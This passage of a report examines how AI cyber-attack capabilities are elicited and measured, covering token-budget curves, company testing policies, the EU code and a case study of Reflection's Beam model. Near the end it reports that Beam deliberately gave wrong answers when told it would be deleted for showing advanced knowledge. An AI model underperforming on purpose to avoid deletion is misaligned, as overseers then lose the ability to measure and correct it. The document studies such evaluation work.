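*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the line through individual tasks. On a single task, success goes from unlikely to likely within a fairly narrow range of token budgets (on a logarithmic scale), which gives an S-shaped curve. When a test contains many tasks whose ranges lie at different points, their average can look like a straight line. The line will then continue only if the test contains more tasks that the model can solve with still larger budgets. Runs that stop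 at 50 million tokens give little evidence about whether it does.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model could tell successive generations of AI models apart from 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, whereas the full evaluation used up to 27 billion, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. But ranking two models is easier than finding out whether one of them crosses 35% at 95 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict, and they conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing budgets.

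AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models at 2.5 million tokens per task, then checked the results at 50 million. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. The shorter runs were enough to estimate how far behind the open-weight models were, but not how capable any of them could be.

Another way to save money is to stop individual runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains one classifier to recognise signs of success and another for signs of failure, then applies both to each step of an agent's work. On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy. It cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%, and changed agents' scores by an average of only 1.1 percentage points.

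That error would be acceptable for most software tests, but in a cyber test it could affect the runs that matter most for the high end of the curve, which are those that fail for tens of millions of tokens and then succeed. These runs may look like failures when the classifier stops them. Evaluators could let a random sample of the apparent failures continue to the full budget and use the results to correct the score.

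The start of a single run is also a poor guide to the rest of it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first 5% to 20% of an autonomous research agent's run and had them forecast the rest. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better than assuming the score would stay the same, because progress came in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches. The models were better at judging several runs of the same task together. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for ranking tasks by how much progress remained rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. If this carries over from research to hacking, evaluators could use short runs to decide which tasks deserve a large budget, though short runs can't replace the large ones.

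### Effort that a token budget leaves out

A curve of capability against tokens covers only one kind of effort. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a custom scaffold could change their results substantially. The high end of their curves therefore represents an attacker with a lot of money for tokens but no special skill. A state agency could also write its own tools, fine-tune a model and study the target, and the curves don't show what it would achieve.

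METR suggests that the effort axis should ideally include all costs. Evaluators could convert expert time into money and show the best result at each total cost, which would at least make the expert work visible. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used, a week of expert work costs about $10,000, the entire budget of RAND's lone professional.

The conversion fails when attackers reuse or share their preparations. A $10,000 scaffold adds $10,000 to the cost of an attack if its owner uses it once, but only $10 per attack if they use it a thousand times. Once someone publishes it, everyone else can use it for free. The same agent could therefore belong at very different points on the axis, depending on who uses it and when.

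Evaluators could instead treat each kind of effort as a separate axis, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four scaffolds, three levels of fine-tuning and three levels of expert help make 36 versions of the agent. Giving each version five attempts at each of 71 tasks, at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, would cost about $128,000 in tokens, excluding training and experts. The total is also hard to predict. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold.

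A large developer could afford that, but time may be harder to find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with computing costs and that some get much less time with models before release than they used to. Evaluators under these constraints are unlikely to complete 36 versions of a test.

### One curve for each level of preparation

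A compromise is to publish a few curves, each for a different level of preparation. There is a partial precedent in Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from early 2025. It gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, predicting scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, varied the preparation but left out gains from larger token budgets, while McFadyen and colleagues did the opposite. Combining the two approaches might give something like this:

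| Curve | Preparation before the test | Attackers it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | A popular public agent with standard hacking tools and no changes | Amateurs |
| Professional | The best of several public scaffolds, with about a week spent fixing faults found in failed attempts | Lone professionals and small criminal groups |
| Extensive | Custom tools, fine-tuning and practice on a copy of the target | Crime syndicates and state agencies, for which it gives a lower bound |

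Three curves would cost about $11,000 in tokens on the same assumptions, though the extensive preparation would cost far more in staff time. Wei and colleagues also recommend separate assessments for targets where a failed attempt affects later ones and targets where it doesn't. Evaluators could do this without further runs by reporting both the single-attempt score and pass@k for each curve.

The distance between the curves would help show whether an attacker could make up for a lack of preparation by buying more tokens. If professional preparation let the model in the earlier example achieve the same results with a quarter of the tokens, its curve would be about 11 points higher at every budget and would reach 35% at about 24 million tokens. That is within the range that the evaluator tested, so the reader would no longer have to extrapolate. An unprepared attacker could match the prepared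 results by buying four times as many tokens. If preparation instead let the model solve tasks that it otherwise never solves, as the Incalmo toolkit did for some older models, an unprepared attacker could not match those results with any token budget.

Separate curves also make it easier to account for methods spreading from professionals to amateurs. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should estimate the risk from amateurs using both the professional curve and the curve for ready-made methods.

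The evaluator still has to decide what counts as each level of effort, which takes some of the same judgement as matched elicitation. But describing what the testers did is easier than guessing what a criminal group would do, and readers who disagree about the attacker can still use the results.

### Who chooses the point on the curve

A curve doesn't determine which point should trigger safeguards. At 10 million tokens the model in the example passes, and at 200 million it probably fails. A developer that wants to release it could publish the full curve and argue that only the low end is realistic. Outsiders could at least see what the developer disregarded, which they can't do with a single score.

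To prevent this, the developer could fix the point before the test by defining the threshold as a score at a stated effort, such as 35% at no more than $100 per attempt on the professional curve. This resembles Zhang's proposal to register attacker profiles in advance and has the same weakness, because a developer could choose a conveniently low sum. The curve shows which level of effort is dangerous, but weighing the downsides of restriction, as in the case for maximum elicitation, also requires an estimate of how likely attackers are to reach that level.

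The most useful figure for this kind of decision may be what METR calls expenditure at a fixed score, the least an attacker would have to spend for the model to reach the threshold. Regulators and security teams can compare a sum of money with an attacker's means more easily than they can interpret a success rate. If the model never reaches the threshold in testing, there is no such figure, and the evaluator should instead report the largest budget tested and the slope at that point, so that a summary doesn't reduce "not reached by 50 million tokens, and gaining five points per doubling" to "below the threshold".

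## What company policies, codes and published tests do

Companies usually decide for themselves how hard to test a model before release. Most large developers describe their approach to elicitation in a published safety policy, and governments have added codes and guidance. Many of these documents base the level of effort on what attackers could do, but they describe the attacker so vaguely that two evaluators could follow the same sentence and use very different amounts of effort.

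### Elicitation standards at six companies

The table classifies the standards that six large developers had in their 2025 policies.

| Company | What testers should do | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approximate the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", using the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses | Mixed |
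| Microsoft | Fine-tune, prompt and scaffold the model for the capability in question, and extrapolate the resources used to those of the relevant attackers | Matched |
| Anthropic | Use enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, on a model without safety training | Matched |
| Meta | Prepare the model with the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use | Matched |
| Google DeepMind | Add scaffolds and other aids, so that the test reflects the systems people are likely to build with the model | Unstated |
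| Amazon | Find the outer limits of the model's dangerous capabilities | Maximum |

Four of the six companies tie their elicitation effort to that of attackers, but none of the six standards specifies a token budget, a number of attempts or a sum of money. An evaluator at Anthropic could therefore take a realistic attacker to be either RAND's lone professional or a crime syndicate with a hundred times that budget.

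OpenAI's standard is the hardest to classify because it starts from an attacker, as matched elicitation does, but has testers use the best scaffolds and settings they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. For a closed model, the standard probably differs from maximum elicitation mainly by leaving out fine-tuning, which OpenAI adds when it plans to release the weights, as it did for gpt-oss.

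Microsoft and Anthropic let evaluators use fewer resources than an attacker has and estimate how much more the model could do with the attacker's resources. This is practical, since no evaluator can spend a year imitating a state agency, but the estimate can be far off. A curve of capability against tokens used gives some basis for predicting the effect of ten times as many tokens. Nobody has a comparable curve for fine-tuning, where the gains in published studies vary widely.

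Amazon's testers try to find the most a model can do, but the company's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks was about helping a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. A model that fails despite the testers' maximum effort is probably below this threshold, but if it succeeds, Amazon still has to find out how much of the ability such a person could use.

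Under Google DeepMind's standard, testers try to anticipate what people will build around a model. The standard doesn't specify an attacker or a maximum level of effort. This approach covers criminals who download popular tools, but gives little guidance about a state agency that builds its own tools in secret.

A standard for elicitation also has little effect if no decision depends on the score. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so a cyber score couldn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards, however much effort testers put into elicitation.

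Companies revise these policies often. Zhang cites newer documents on capability thresholds, published by Anthropic and Meta in 2026, which may set different elicitation standards from the ones in the table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to its policy, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. No heading in that list mentions cyberattacks or elicitation.

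### Promising to match attackers and justifying the match

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies and looked for a justification that elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. In its sentence about extrapolating to the relevant attackers, Microsoft only states an aim. To justify its elicitation, the company would also have to explain which attackers it means, what they can spend, and why its tests come close enough to those attackers' efforts.

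Policies rarely contain that kind of reasoning on any subject. Stelling and colleagues gave companies overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas they assessed. They suggest that companies can borrow good governance from other industries but may still have to invent ways of analysing the risks of advanced AI.

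All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept. This makes it harder to decide how much elicitation is enough. If a company has never said what probability of a serious attack it would tolerate, it can't explain why another month of work on the scaffold is or isn't worth the money.

The review covers only what companies wrote, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tests badly. A company may test thoroughly despite having a vague policy, or ignore a precise one.

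Some of these policies now have legal force. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody is sure what counts as a violation. The law could discourage companies from making precise commitments, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to test with 100 million tokens per attempt than a promise to consider realistic attackers.

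### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more demanding standard than most of the company policies. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, or by fine-tuning the model. They also agree to at least match the elicitation that people who want to misuse the model could realistically manage, and to reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities during a test.

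The code requires companies that sign it to at least match the attacker. If evaluators elsewhere routinely use better methods than a given criminal could, a signatory can't use that criminal's limits as a reason to do less. But the code doesn't set numerical thresholds, and a company and a regulator could disagree about what the state of the art is for a cyber range.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act itself is binding, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have to show this in some other way.

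### Guidance from NIST and the international network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published non-binding draft guidance on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that guidance. The network links nine countries and the EU, and wrote its advice, also non-binding, for independent testers.

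The network says evaluators should elicit capabilities to the level their question requires, which "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities". An evaluator who wants to know what typical users get should reproduce typical conditions (matched elicitation), while one who wants the upper bound (maximum elicitation) may need to revise the prompt several times to reduce refusals. The network leaves open whether a lower-compute version of a test can count as good practice.

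The document formally excludes tests of agents, although the network says many of its practices apply to them too. One of these practices is to separate how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do.

Another practice is to keep the final test tasks separate from those used to improve the agent. The network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, adjusting the prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and using the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. It calls tuning on the final test tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

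This makes the score more honest but less precise. If a model solves about half of n tasks, the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

For 50 tasks, that is 7 percentage points. If the evaluator sets aside only 10 to 15 tasks for the final test, it rises to 13 to 16 points, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

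The rule also fits some attackers better than others. A criminal who uses the same agent against hundreds of unfamiliar companies is in much the same position as an evaluator testing on unseen tasks. A state agency that has built a copy of one company's network will tune its agent on that target, so a score on unseen tasks understates what it can do. An evaluator could report one score on unseen tasks and another on tasks the agent was tuned on, and say which attacker each represents.

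### How much access outside testers get

A good standard doesn't help testers who lack the time or access to follow it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks with a new model. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lone professional attacker RAND describes has several weeks, so even an excellent testing team may be unable to match an ordinary professional criminal's preparation.

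What testers can measure also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read what the model writes, sometimes including its reasoning. They can still measure a good deal if the company gives them a version that doesn't refuse. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Only white-box access lets testers fine-tune the model, so without it they can't test what an attacker could do by stealing the weights and retraining the model.

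Testers with no access before release are at a greater disadvantage because they have to use the public product. Its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and its request limits may leave testers with too few runs for a reliable result.

The EU code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose that these correspond to three levels:

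| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative |

This is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the code. If regulators adopted it, black-box access with little information could count as best practice, which seems too weak for a test meant to rule out dangerous cyber capability. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL3 for models whose release depends on the test.

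A tester with more access could leak company secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks through technical controls and legal agreements. For example, a company could let testers run certain analyses on its own servers without giving them the weights.

### What Reflection disclosed about Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a useful case for judging how much readers can learn about elicitation from a developer's own account. Beam is the US developer's first open-weight model, and Reflection can't take back the weights once they are released, even if the tests missed something.

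Reflection used 50 private CTFs from Irregular for the cyber test. Ten were long, multi-stage challenges from CyScenarioBench, and the other 40 each tested a single skill. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It had the second-highest number of successes on the 14 hard challenges among the models compared, and it failed the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50, and the others solved between 6 and 30.

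| Setting | What Reflection states in the cyber section | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | At most 1,000 commands per challenge | Tokens, cost and reasoning effort, and how many failed runs reached the limit |
| Attempts | The number of challenges solved | How many attempts the model had at each one |
| Scaffold | The public version of Mirror, Reflection's own scaffold, without tuning for cybersecurity | How much a better scaffold would add |
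| Fine-tuning | Nothing | What the model could do after an attacker had trained it on hacking |
| Expert time | No human help during a run | Whether anyone read the failed runs and fixed faults |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | How many failures were refusals |
| Attacker | None | Whose effort the test represents |

Reflection discloses more than many published tests, particularly about the scaffold's weaknesses. But "1,000 commands" describes a budget only loosely. When Irregular gave other models up to 1,000 turns, a run could cost anywhere from less than $1 to nearly $100. AISI, by comparison, published the token budget for its cyber ranges along with the results.

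Beam failed five of the easy challenges, even though it did better than nearly every other model on the hard ones. Most of the models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. This is the most puzzling part of Beam's result, because a model that simply lacked skill would normally solve the easy challenges and fail the hard ones. Some of the five failures may be what METR calls spurious, caused by a refusal or a fault in the scaffold, and some may be bad luck if Beam had only one attempt at each challenge.

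Refusals are a plausible cause of the five failures. In Reflection's tests of conversations, Beam turned down or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests about cyberattacks, compared with 67% for Kimi K3. Those tests didn't use CTFs, so they don't show that Beam refused any of the 50 challenges. Reading the five logs would probably show whether it did, and would take an afternoon. If all five failures turned out to be spurious, Beam's score would rise by ten percentage points.

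Reflection describes its biology tests in much more detail in the same report. It gives the token limits, says that each model had three attempts at every task, and reports refusals separately. On one DNA design task, it reports that Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. Four of the five failures were invalid designs and one was a refusal. Reflection excluded two further attempts because they ran out of time. The same information about the cyber test would fill much of the right-hand column.

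Reflection accepts that a stronger scaffold would probably raise Beam's score, but doubts, because the CyScenarioBench challenges are long and complex, that the scaffold explains why Beam solved so few of them. The ARTEMIS results suggest otherwise, since that scaffold helped GPT-5 far more on a large network than on short CTFs. The model also matters. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the previous average success rate on CyScenarioBench.

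Fine-tuning is a bigger omission for an open-weight model. Reflection left exploits, malware code and similar material out of Beam's training data, which should make the model less useful to attackers as released. But anyone who downloads the weights can train it on such material, so a test of the unmodified model can't show how much of this protection would remain after fine-tuning. The worst-case study that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss would have been a good precedent to follow.

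A separate experiment also gives a small reason to check the cyber test's logs for deliberate underperformance. Reflection told models that they would be deleted if they showed advanced knowledge. Beam gave wrong answers on purpose often enough for Reflection to study the behaviour, while GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model, didn't. An automated monitor detected Beam's deception with high accuracy. Nothing suggests that Beam underperformed on purpose in the cyber test, but running the same kind of monitor on those logs would be easy.

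### Measuring a model against its competitors

Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", the rating its policy gives to models that don't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Besides Beam's score, Reflection's reasons included that attackers already have comparable tools and that open release helps defenders. Irregular also carried out an independent cyber evaluation before the release.

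Under-elicitation doesn't distort this comparison if a weak scaffold lowers every model's score by the same amount. But scaffolds don't affect all models equally, and some models do much better in their own developer's agent, as Kimi-K2.6 did in *SWE-Test*. If Reflection ran the competing models in Mirror too, as its description suggests, it may have underestimated what attackers can already do with them and so overstated how much Beam adds to the threat. Mirror could also have held Beam back more than the others, in which case the test would understate Beam's added threat, which is the more dangerous error.

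Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can slip across the industry when companies measure risk relative to one another. Suppose each new open-weight model solves 5% more of a test than the last one, and every developer considers that increase immaterial. After five releases, attackers have a model that solves 25% more, and no developer has reported a material change. Developers would prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference point.

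### System cards for the leading closed models

Developers of closed models usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model meets the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access". The right tools could be a free scaffold and a command line, which most criminals who get past the safeguards have, or they could include a specialised toolkit and a copy of the target, which far fewer have. The difference may not have mattered for OpenAI's decision to strengthen its safeguards, but a company that wants to know which criminals to worry about needs to know which tools were meant.

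Cards can also change after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to Astra's card and noted the date of the change. Anyone comparing scores from two cards should check that both come from the same version of the test, which a dated list of changes makes possible.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A cyber score for Mythos 5.2 is therefore the better guide to what the model can do, and a score for Fable 5.2 is closer to what a member of the public can get from it.

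Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Token budgets don't account for this difference in speed. A criminal group with money but only a week to work could get up to 2.5 times as much work from each agent. It could also run several agents at once, but that helps less when each step of an attack depends on the one before.

In the card for the previous versions, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including ExploitGym, which it describes as a set of 898 since-fixed flaws in many software projects. Four research institutions developed ExploitGym, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies that use a shared test like this run the same tasks, but their scores are comparable only if they also disclose their token budgets,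 number of attempts and scaffolds.

Test results reported under one model name can come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI found that this explained part of a dispute over whether people had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because some outside comparisons had used an earlier version. Many of the tests in those comparisons were also too easy to distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, since both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a clear gap in their ability to write exploits.
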